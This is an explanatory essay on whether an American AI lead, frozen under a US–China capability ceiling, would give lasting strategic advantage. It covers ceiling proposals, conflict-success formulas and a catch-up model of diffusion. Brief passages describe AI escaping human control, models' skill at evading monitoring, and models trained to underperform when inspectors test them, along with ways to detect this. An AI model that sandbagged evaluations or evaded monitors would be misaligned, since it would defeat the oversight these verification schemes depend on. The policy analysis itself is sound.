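# Whether an AI lead frozen below a capability ceiling gives lasting strategic advantage

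## What would a capability ceiling freeze, and what counts as a lead under it?

Most development of highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) takes place in the United States and China, and American companies are ahead. Several recent proposals would have the two countries agree on a capability ceiling, a limit on how capable AI systems may become. Negotiators could define the limit directly, by how systems perform on tests, or through a proxy such as the amount of computation used to build them. The usual motive is the worry that AI far more capable than humans could escape human control or arrive faster than governments can respond. A ceiling would also stop the race while one side was ahead, and it is not obvious what advantage that side would keep.

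On one view, the leader's economic, military and intelligence gains would compound even after its models stopped improving, perhaps until it had a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to impose its will on all others). On another view, the lead would be strategically minor, because two countries with nearly equal AI of modest ability could do nearly the same things with it. Both views depend on what exactly the ceiling stops and what people mean when they say that America leads.

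### Building a model and running it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Current examples include Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT, from its rival OpenAI. Developers train these models in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict how each passage continues. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results.

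Both stages use compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI. Developers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, would need about 63 years to perform 10^24 FLOP at half its rated speed. A thousand of them would need a little over three weeks.

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Inference, which means running the model to answer questions, doesn't change them. A company can copy the file onto as many chips as it owns and serve millions of customers at once without making the model more capable.

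This is why a government could halt training and leave the AI business running. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a very simple version, in which the government orders AI companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Companies could then not train better models, but they would still earn revenue from the ones they had. The group concedes that companies might still stockpile training data for later, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

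Such a ceiling freezes the ability of the best model. But the number of copies running and what people do with them could keep changing for years.

### Four things that people call a lead

The most common measure of a lead is time. The raw lead is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level of capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the strongest of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so the raw lead was about three months.

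Other estimates are longer. In *America and China*, an essay published on 12 November 2026 in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Part of the difference may come from models that companies use internally but have not released, which Raschka's method leaves out. Raschka also compares open models with closed ones, not China with America directly. For example, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the closed frontier by 177 days, and that gap does not measure one country's lead over another.

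The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two sides' best systems at one moment. Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a gap of 31 points. For scale, an American model had passed 323 about six months before.

The gap is a better guide to a frozen lead than the raw lead, which keeps growing under a ceiling even when no model changes. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because time had passed. Neither Kimi nor the older model it matched had changed. If both countries had stopped on 3 December, then a year later the raw lead would be about fifteen months and the gap would still be 31 points.

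The gap in ability that a one-month lead represents also changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests into one scale, and finds that the score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Since then, a one-month lead has represented nearly twice as large a gap in ability as before.

The size of the lead would also depend heavily on the date of the freeze. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that the new Chinese model had scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two points ahead of three other leading American models. Six weeks later, Fable 5.2 was out and the gap looked larger. The two indices use different scales, so the gaps can't be compared directly, but a freeze in late October would have left the two sides' public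 models nearly level.

Compute is a third kind of lead, and the widest. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China. Wang thinks the gap is still growing because American export controls keep China from getting the newest chips, and expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. But China has added far more electricity generating capacity since 2020, nearly 2,000 gigawatts against roughly 200 in the United States.

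A compute lead lets a country train stronger models and run more copies of the models it has. A capability ceiling would stop the training of stronger models, but most ceilings would not limit the number of copies. Even if two countries had the same model and gave the same share of their chips to running it, the one with seven times the compute could run about seven copies for each of its rival's, or let each copy work longer on a problem.

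The last kind of lead is in adoption, meaning how far an economy, an army or an intelligence agency has put AI to productive use. The data on this are poor, and it is not clear that America is ahead. Wang credits China with better coordinated efforts to spread AI through its economy and with an explicit state focus on manufacturing, but also sees great energy among American businesses. The essay's only related statistic comes from a survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, in which 84 per cent of Chinese people reported optimism about AI, more than double the American share. Optimism may make adoption easier, but the survey figure does not measure how many factories or offices use the technology.

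### Freezing the gap or closing it

Agreements that go by the name of a freeze can do opposite things to a lead. In a freeze in place, each side stops where it stands. Under a common ceiling, the side behind may keep advancing until it reaches the same limit as the leader. Put the leader's best model at level 10 and the follower's at level 8:

- Freeze in place: 10 and 8 at signing, 10 and 8 five years later. The gap stays at 2.
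- Common ceiling at 10: 10 and 8 at signing, 10 and 10 once the follower has caught up. The gap falls to 0.

Catch-up time is the number of months the follower needs to get from 8 to 10. It may differ from the raw lead, because repeating an advance is a different task from making it first.

The two sides could also raise the ceiling together, from 10 to 12 and later to 14, as they come to trust their safeguards. The effect on the lead depends on when the ceiling moves. If it moves only after both sides have reached it, the gap closes at every step. If it moves as soon as the leader is ready, the leader can reach each new level first, and the lead keeps reopening. A ceiling set well above both sides has a similar effect at the start, because the leader reaches it first and is alone there for a while.

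### Where the proposals set the limit

Proposed ceilings differ enormously in height. A very low one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. The institute's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

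To make cheating hard, the draft forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At the half speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the banned level, but only two weeks to reach the monitored one.

This ceiling was already below the frontier when it appeared in November 2025. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, and they describe models of this kind as only near the frontier. The draft would still let people use current AI. In the example, new models could reach perhaps level 7, while the existing models at levels 10 and 8 stayed in use.

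The draft agreement seems to freeze existing models in place and hold any new ones under a common, lower ceiling. Scher and colleagues list among its costs that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That is clearly right if the lead means the power to keep pulling ahead, but less clearly right if it means the gap between models already in use, because the follower could no longer close that gap by training something bigger. The follower might still close it with better methods. The same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year as algorithms and data improve, which is why the draft also restricts research.

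The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and generally known as Plan A, sets its ceiling far higher. In its scenario, which the group recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the deal as a "verified slowdown". The pause comes at around the level of the top human experts. The group calls systems beyond that point Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI that outdoes the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

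Plan A is one of the ceilings that both sides raise together. After a halt to new training, work resumes under joint rules, and the leading companies must share their algorithms with one another. That would give the follower much of the leader's knowledge, whatever the plan did to the balance in chips. Each government would also audit the other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States would be confident that its auditors could inspect at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, and China could check nearly all of America's.

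A ceiling can also apply to a single use of AI. In its paper on the American frontier, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies might do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If America's raw lead is three to nine months, as estimated, a nine-month rule that bound only American companies would leave them doing research with models no better than China's current best, and possibly worse.

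The newest proposal, from OpenAI, specifies no capability level. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles. One is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

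Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman leave open where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They do suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Their proposal addresses AI laboratories, so it would not be enough to establish a limit between the United States and China.

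They offer a measure, perplexity, instead of a level. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reading a passage assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the words that actually come next, its loss is the average of −ln p over all N words, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. At one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a ceiling on capability would be a lower limit on perplexity.

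Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure a few days before and released the company's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The commentator is unsure that perplexity is exactly right but prefers it to compute alone, because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A FLOP limit like the one in the 2025 draft misses such gains, but perplexity would catch those that show up in pretraining.

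A limit on loss would not catch every gain in capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but objects that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

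*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but were 22 points apart in capability. Two countries could therefore be at the same loss limit while one had much better AI. A shared ceiling on loss would let the follower catch up in pretraining but would not reduce any lead America has in reinforcement learning. That lead could even grow if, as Kaplan expects, a limit on pretraining alone pushed laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage for AI behaviour. A developer could also cheat easily by altering the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

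Kaplan's remedy, according to 凤凰网科技, is to keep watching loss and also track the finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on the finished model's overall ability would come closest to the "level 10" of the example, but a developer could train a model to underperform when inspectors test it. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, to see what it can really do, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

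## Why does the height of the ceiling matter so much?

Much of the argument about what an AI lead is worth goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under his definition, an actor has this advantage only if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination". A country that could win most trade disputes, or even most wars, would not meet it.

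According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea became popular in Washington policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at nearly everything) was close and would arrive suddenly. American policy then came to centre on slowing China down by restricting its supply of chips.

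Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* (Lowy Institute) quotes Dan Wang's annual letter for 2025, which describes two ways a superintelligence could give a country a strategic advantage. It might develop cyber weapons that cripple an enemy's command and control, or it might keep improving itself until the country that controls it has a scientific lead nobody can close. Wang doubts that either advantage would last unless it was immediately decisive, because Chinese laboratories are close behind and the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

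Self-improvement matters in this debate because it can turn a short lead into an enormous gap in capability. Suppose AI takes over AI research, and each new level of capability takes half as long to reach as the one before. The first level takes eight months, the second four, the third two, the fourth one, and so on. A follower makes the same progress six months later.

- Month 8: the leader reaches level 1. The follower is still at level 0.
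- Month 15: the leader reaches level 4. The follower reached level 1 only a month ago.

The follower stays six months behind, but the capability gap has grown from one level to three, and in this simple arithmetic it becomes infinite by month 16. A ceiling at level 1 would stop the leader in month 8, and a follower that was free to continue would catch up in month 14.

Real progress may not speed up like this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point to diminishing returns from adding compute and data. They also allow that AI might find more efficient ways to train its successors, which could then find still better ones. They call it a key uncertainty whether those gains would shrink with each round. Many supporters of a ceiling want to stop development before anyone finds out. If they succeeded, the leader could no longer use its lead to get further ahead,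 and the remaining question would be how much a fixed gap is worth.

### One level ahead or fifteen

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against a race to AGI rather than for or against a freeze, but part of their argument applies directly to a freeze. They number the levels of AI capability, starting from 1 for the current frontier. There may be no level N at which AI gives its owner dominance over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N−1, though people who want to race seem to imagine there is. The owner of level 30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

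If a freeze in place leaves the leader at level 10 and the follower at level 8, the follower lacks only what levels 9 and 10 add. The lead is decisive only if one of those steps is decisive, or if the two together are. The progress both sides have made since 2020 gives neither an advantage over the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect gradual gains. They cite Ding and Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries seldom turn such advances into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help build them. On this view, a country would need a very large lead to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

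The usual objection to the argument is that an intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a huge one within months. One reply is that such an explosion would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and a country gets no strategic advantage from an AI it can't control. This reply is not fully convincing, because the country might still keep control. But if the capability ceiling holds, the objection mostly no longer applies, so the argument is stronger for a freeze than for the race it was written about.

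### What a decisive step would look like

A decisive step against a country with nuclear weapons would have to remove the threat of retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might do this. Better intelligence analysis could reveal where a rival keeps its warheads, missiles and submarines, and fast autonomous weapons could strike those nuclear forces or the systems that command them.

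Small improvements in capability can matter a great deal. Suppose a country relies on ten hidden nuclear launchers, and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the rival finds all ten about 35 per cent of the time. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the rival finds all ten about 90 per cent of the time. A single level of AI capability might conceivably make that difference. The attacker would still face about a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation, and would need many sensors and weapons, which take years to build and are hard to hide.

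The atomic bomb is the obvious historical candidate for a decisive step. Roggeveen thinks the race for it mattered in the Second World War, but is less sure that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, notes that America's nuclear dominance lasted only four years. In those years America did not come close to dominating the Soviet Union. The case is an imperfect test because a government more willing to threaten nuclear war might have gained more from the monopoly. But if four years alone with the bomb did not meet Bostrom's standard, a lead of a few months in the kind of AI now in use is unlikely to.

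Automating AI research is a different sort of candidate because it would not defeat anyone by itself. An AI that could do the work of a whole laboratory would matter for the higher levels of capability it made reachable, and a ceiling would block those levels for as long as it held.

### When progress has a limit

Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the US government, describe eight possible worlds in their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each world combines answers to three questions: whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged", whether catching up is easy or hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

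Progress is "bounded" if it runs into limits, at least for a while, and "jagged" if it is uneven, so that a system may be superb at mathematics or coding but poor at judgment or physical work. If progress leads to superintelligence, the essay says, "even a narrow lead could prove decisive". If progress is bounded, using AI at home and spreading it abroad matter more than reaching the frontier first.

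Agreeing to a ceiling would in effect move the two countries from the first kind of world to the second. Sullivan and Feldman raise the idea of a mutual restraint agreement in the world where superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing. They expect it to be fragile because distrust would be high, compliance would be hard to check and each side could gain a great deal by breaking it.

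If the agreement held, four of their worlds would remain possible. In a freeze in place, China would not advance towards the frontier. If catching up was also hard, the United States would have a comfortable lead and time to entrench it, for example through new medicines and stronger industries. If catching up was easy, AI would resemble many earlier technologies, and the contest would be over whose systems the rest of the world adopted, much as it was with 5G mobile networks.

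If every country faces the same ceiling, China could keep working towards it. Sullivan and Feldman expect a grinding innovation race if breakthroughs are hard to copy. If they are easy to copy, no country can monopolise them for long, and the advantage goes to whoever commercialises them faster.

The essay is a planning tool and gives no odds for any of these worlds. It also describes limits that come from the technology, whereas under a treaty both sides would know, or at least suspect, that better AI was possible. But it explains why people who agree on the size of America's lead can disagree completely about its value. Many of those who call the lead decisive assume that progress will continue.

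Jaggedness is also a problem for any ceiling on overall ability. A model could stay under the limit on average and still be far better than any human at one dangerous task, such as finding flaws in military software. If a decisive step does lie below a ceiling, it may well be a narrow skill like this. Negotiators could set separate limits for the skills they fear most, but they would have to identify those skills in advance.

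### How much a small edge decides

None of this puts a number on a small edge. Economists who study conflict have a formula that can at least show what the number depends on. If a and b are the strengths of the two sides, the first side's chance of winning is

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes the formula from the economist Gordon Tullock and applies it to wars, lawsuits, strikes and elections. One can also read p as a share of the prize, where the two sides divide it. The exponent m measures how sharply an edge in strength decides the outcome. When the sides are equal, p is 50 per cent whatever the value of m. When one side is 10 per cent stronger, m makes all the difference:

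- m = 1: the stronger side wins 52 per cent of the time.
- m = 3: 57 per cent.
- m = 10: 72 per cent.
- m = 30: 95 per cent.

As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, however small its edge. Hirshleifer notes that Frederick Lanchester's standard equations for military combat rest on this extreme assumption. By the same formula, to have a 90 per cent chance of winning, a side needs nine times its rival's strength when m is 1, but only about 25 per cent more strength than its rival when m is 10.

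The argument about capability levels fits this formula well. If each level makes a country 10 per cent stronger and m is 3, a lead of one level gives a 57 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of fifteen levels gives 99 per cent. A long enough series of steps is decisive even though no single step is. With m at 30, a single level would nearly decide the outcome, so whether a small frozen lead is decisive depends heavily on m.

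Nobody knows what m is for AI, and it probably differs from one field to another. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) reports that a high m suits conventional war and a low m suits guerrilla war, where a weaker side can hide and wait. By the same reasoning, m might be high when two sides race to find the same software flaw, because the first to find it can use it or fix it. It is probably lower in commerce, where people still buy a slightly worse product if it is cheaper.

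A low m does not make a lead harmless if the same rivals meet repeatedly. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), Hirshleifer argues that each success makes further success easier, so one side is likely to become dominant in the long run unless m is relatively low. The formula also does not include what the winner gets. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium on superintelligence, uses a separate number for this, from 0 for no advantage to 1 for winner takes all. A ceiling could reduce what the winner gets even in a field where it did not change m.

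Hirshleifer also offers a second formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of their ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

Here k plays the same role as m. Hirshleifer thinks this version suits conflicts with places of refuge and imperfect information, where the weaker side need not lose everything. A rivalry between nuclear powers seems closer to that than to an open battlefield. This formula also makes the height of the ceiling matter directly. With k at 0.04, strengths of 110 and 100 give the leader a 60 per cent chance. If AI makes both sides ten times stronger, to 1,100 and 1,000, the leader's chance rises to 98 per cent, although its edge is still 10 per cent. In the first formula, the same change would leave the leader's chance unchanged.

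### Three heights compared

With roughly seven times China's compute, the United States could run about seven copies of a model for each copy China runs. How much this helps depends on how much of the work AI can do without people.

The example is a project that would take 100 days if people did all of it. On the part that AI can do, the follower uses 10 copies of a model and the leader uses 70 copies of the same model. The calculation rests on the generous assumption that 10 copies do this part ten times faster than people, and 70 copies seventy times faster. The first column lists invented shares of the project that AI can do, representing a low, a middle and a high ceiling. The last two columns apply the first formula, treating speed as strength.

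| Share of the work AI can do | Follower's time | Leader's time | Leader's speed advantage | Leader's chance, m = 1 | Leader's chance, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 days | 51 days | 1.08 times | 52% | 56% |
| 90% | 19 days | 11 days | 1.7 times | 63% | 83% |
| 100% | 10 days | 1.4 days | 7 times | 88% | over 99% |

When AI can do half the work, people must do the other half, which takes 50 days no matter how many copies of the AI are running, so the leader's huge advantage in compute is almost useless. The leader gets the full benefit of that advantage when AI can do everything. Real projects can't be divided so neatly among copies, so the table overstates the effect of extra compute, but more human work would still reduce the benefit.

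A ceiling below today's models, like the 10^24 FLOP limit on new models in the 2025 draft agreement, would leave the least room for a lasting advantage. Developers have already built and released everything it would allow. The United States was ahead at each of those levels, usually by months, and did not gain anything like domination over China. This is fairly good evidence that no capability below such a ceiling is decisive, but it is incomplete because companies and armies are still learning to use these models and some effects may be years away.

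A ceiling just below automated AI research would allow some advances that nobody has yet seen. Models at that level could do large parts of most intellectual jobs, but people would still have to choose the goals, check the results and handle whatever the models did badly. The leader might gain a useful edge in several fields, and an unexpectedly strong narrow skill could increase it. The ceiling would be hard to define because AI already helps with AI research, and negotiators would have to decide how much help to allow.

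A ceiling at the level of the top human experts, where Plan A would pause, leaves far more room for a lead to matter. AI at that level could take over AI research, since the best AI researchers are top experts. Both countries would have systems that could build stronger ones, and only the agreement would prevent this. A country's supply of expert labour would also depend mainly on its chips and electricity rather than on how many experts it had trained. Two countries with identical models could then differ enormously in how much science, engineering and military planning they did.

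*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a world much like this one, in which AI can fully replace human labour. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations of a leader and a follower under widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in some, but in others even a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance, which could happen without an intelligence explosion.

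Two other feedback loops were enough. In one, wider use of AI produces experience that improves the AI. In the other, profits from AI pay for more hardware, which allows still wider use. A strict capability ceiling would block the first loop, at least where the experience produced more capable models. It would not affect the second unless it also limited chips.

Sytsma assumes in the simulations that AI systems work reliably and stay under control, and presents the results as a guide to what is possible, not a forecast. The results suggest that a follower does much better by responding while the economic gap is still small. If the ceiling is at top expert level, China would therefore have good reason to add chips and power stations from the first day of the freeze.

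## How long does a lead in AI models last once the leader stops?

An obvious guess is that a six-month lead lasts six months after the leader stops, since a follower that keeps working should take that long to reach the leader's level. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) makes a similar assumption, that the leading AI companies could pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company.

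The lead could last longer than that, because followers copy the leader, and a leader that has stopped gives them less and less to copy. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, turns this idea into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper about pauses in AI development. The formula applies when the follower is allowed to keep advancing, either because the leader has stopped alone or because the two sides have agreed on a common ceiling at the leader's level. It doesn't apply when both sides obey a freeze at their current levels, since the follower then can't catch up.

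### The catch-up formula

The follower in Gan's model advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion, the spread of techniques from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ (delta), of the capability gap each month. When the gap is G, the follower gains a + δG per month.

The catch-up time follows in three steps:

1. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. If the gap at that moment is G₀, the speed is a + δG₀. This equals a(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of what the follower gains from diffusion to what it gains from its own research.
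2. Every point that comes off the gap takes δ off the follower's speed, so the speed decays at the rate δ. After t months it is a(1 + u)e^(−δt).
3. When the follower draws level, the gap is zero and only its own research is left, so its speed is a. The speed must therefore fall by a factor of 1 + u, and at the rate δ this takes

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Suppose the gap is 60 points and both sides were gaining 10 points a month before the leader stopped, so the raw lead is six months. If about 8 of the follower's 10 points came from diffusion and 2 from its own research, then u is about 3.9, δ is about 0.133, and the follower catches up in twelve months, twice the raw lead.

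| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 35 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because the follower can copy only techniques that the leader has and it lacks. That stock is large at first, but it shrinks with each technique the follower masters, and a leader that has stopped adds no new ones. The follower closes the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research, which is much slower.

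In this example, the leader stays ahead for twelve months, but half of the gap is gone in less than four months and more than two-thirds in six. The leader is only slightly ahead for the second half of the year.

Gan presents the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do. The twelve months is an input to the model, not a result. The AI Futures Project had suggested a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, and Gan worked backwards to the amount of diffusion that would make both true. Diffusion has to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, about 80 per cent if it is six months, and 58 per cent if it is eight months.

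The expected catch-up time is therefore shorter if Chinese laboratories do most of their own work. By the same formula, a follower would close a six-month lead in a little over eight months if half of its progress came from diffusion, and in exactly six months if it copied nothing.

Gan also runs a fuller version, in which compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up AI research. The catch-up time is still twelve months, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. But if the follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it closes the six-month lead in 4.4 months, because its research keeps getting faster. Growing compute also shortens the catch-up time while both sides are paused, which matters if one of them later breaks the agreement.

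### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that only slows down can stay ahead indefinitely. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards

(v − a) / δ

The gap never reaches zero if the leader's speed, v, is at least as large as a, the part of the follower's speed that comes from the follower's own research. In the example, a is 2 points a month, a fifth of the leader's old pace. If the leader moves more slowly than that and both sides carry on, the follower eventually overtakes it.

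A leader gaining 4 points a month would stay ahead, but its lead would shrink from 60 points to about 15 and remain there. At exactly 2 points a month, the lead would keep shrinking towards zero without ever reaching it.

In Gan's fuller version, a leader normally puts half of its compute into research but could keep its lead with less than 1 per cent. The figure is this low because Gan assumes that the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability, and that doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute. Matching a slow follower therefore takes very little compute. If the follower's own research ran at half the leader's full speed instead, the leader would need to put 12.5 per cent of its compute into research by the same calculation.

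The condition matters most for an agreement between the United States and China if the two sides raise the ceiling gradually. A ceiling that rose at least as fast as China's research advanced would let the United States stay ahead, provided American companies advanced as soon as the rules allowed.

### How much the follower copies

Gan inferred the 80 per cent figure rather than measuring it. Measuring it would require separating what Chinese laboratories achieve themselves from what they get from America, which is hard to do from outside.

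The forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones (domestic compute, talent and data) and ones that come from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return home, training tasks bought from American suppliers, the use of American models to help with research, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The post gives distillation particular attention because it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively easy to do something about.

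This division differs slightly from the one in the formula. A smuggled chip comes from America, but it works just as well after American companies stop improving their models, so the formula should count it with the follower's own research. The benefit of distillation does fade, because a model learns much less from one that is barely better. If smuggled chips account for a large part of what China gets from America, its progress will slow less than the 80 per cent figure implies.

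The AI Futures Project supports slowing American companies even without a treaty, arguing that China would slow down too as diffusion fades. Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

There is good evidence that AI capabilities spread quickly. Abiri (2025) collects much of it in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to argue against the "durable lead assumption", his term for the belief that a burst of fast, lightly regulated development can produce a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close. People who hold this belief point to the enormous cost of data centres, controls on chip exports, and the difficulty customers have switching AI providers.

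Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites in reply Stanford's figures on the gap between the best American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, the American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. Meanwhile, the United States had about ten times China's AI compute and nearly twelve times its private AI investment.

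He names several routes by which the lead leaked away:

- Costs fell. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.
- Developers published their work. Almost two-thirds of the large general-purpose models that came out in 2023 were open-source, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked that March.
- People moved. In 2022, 47 per cent of top AI researchers had done their first degree in China, and contracts can't stop them from taking their general skills to a new job.

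Some of this evidence makes the convergence look greater than it is. The MMLU benchmark had become easy for the best models by the end of 2024, so models with similarly high scores may still differ a lot in ability. Abiri also cites the $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent on training a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, but accepts that developing it probably cost much more.

Later evidence is less favourable to Abiri. The 2026 estimates already described put China's best models three to nine months behind, nearly two years after the gap on Chatbot Arena had almost vanished. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) calculates a six-month lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Gan's model would produce roughly this kind of persistent gap, because a follower that copies a moving leader narrows the gap for a while and then trails at a steady distance.

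The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, predicted that the gap in capability would widen as chip controls took effect. It argued that greater compute lets a country train better models, use them more widely and run the experiments that lead to further breakthroughs. The 2026 estimates don't clearly show widening, but they suggest that the near-parity of early 2025 was either temporary or partly an artifact of the tests.

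Abiri's narrower point still holds. He was writing about a race in which the leader keeps advancing, and even there the lead has been a matter of months. Under a common ceiling the leader stops, so the lead would last many years only if the follower were very slow.

Policies to slow the follower would not prolong the lead much, at least in Gan's scenario. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at American laboratories, extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, extends it from 12 months to 13.5. A few extra months could be valuable in a short pause but make little difference to a ceiling meant to last ten years.

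### A theft would end the lead at once

The formula treats diffusion as gradual. Stealing a model's weights would give the follower the leader's best model immediately, without any catch-up time.

Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a capable state could easily steal a model's weights, because small cybersecurity companies have broken into frontier laboratories within hours. In July, for example, a startup called Hacktron took over the accounts of two OpenAI employees. Taking over an employee's account is not the same as copying an unreleased model's weights, so the case is better evidence of weak security than of how easily the weights could be stolen. But a government's hackers would have more time, money and people than a startup.

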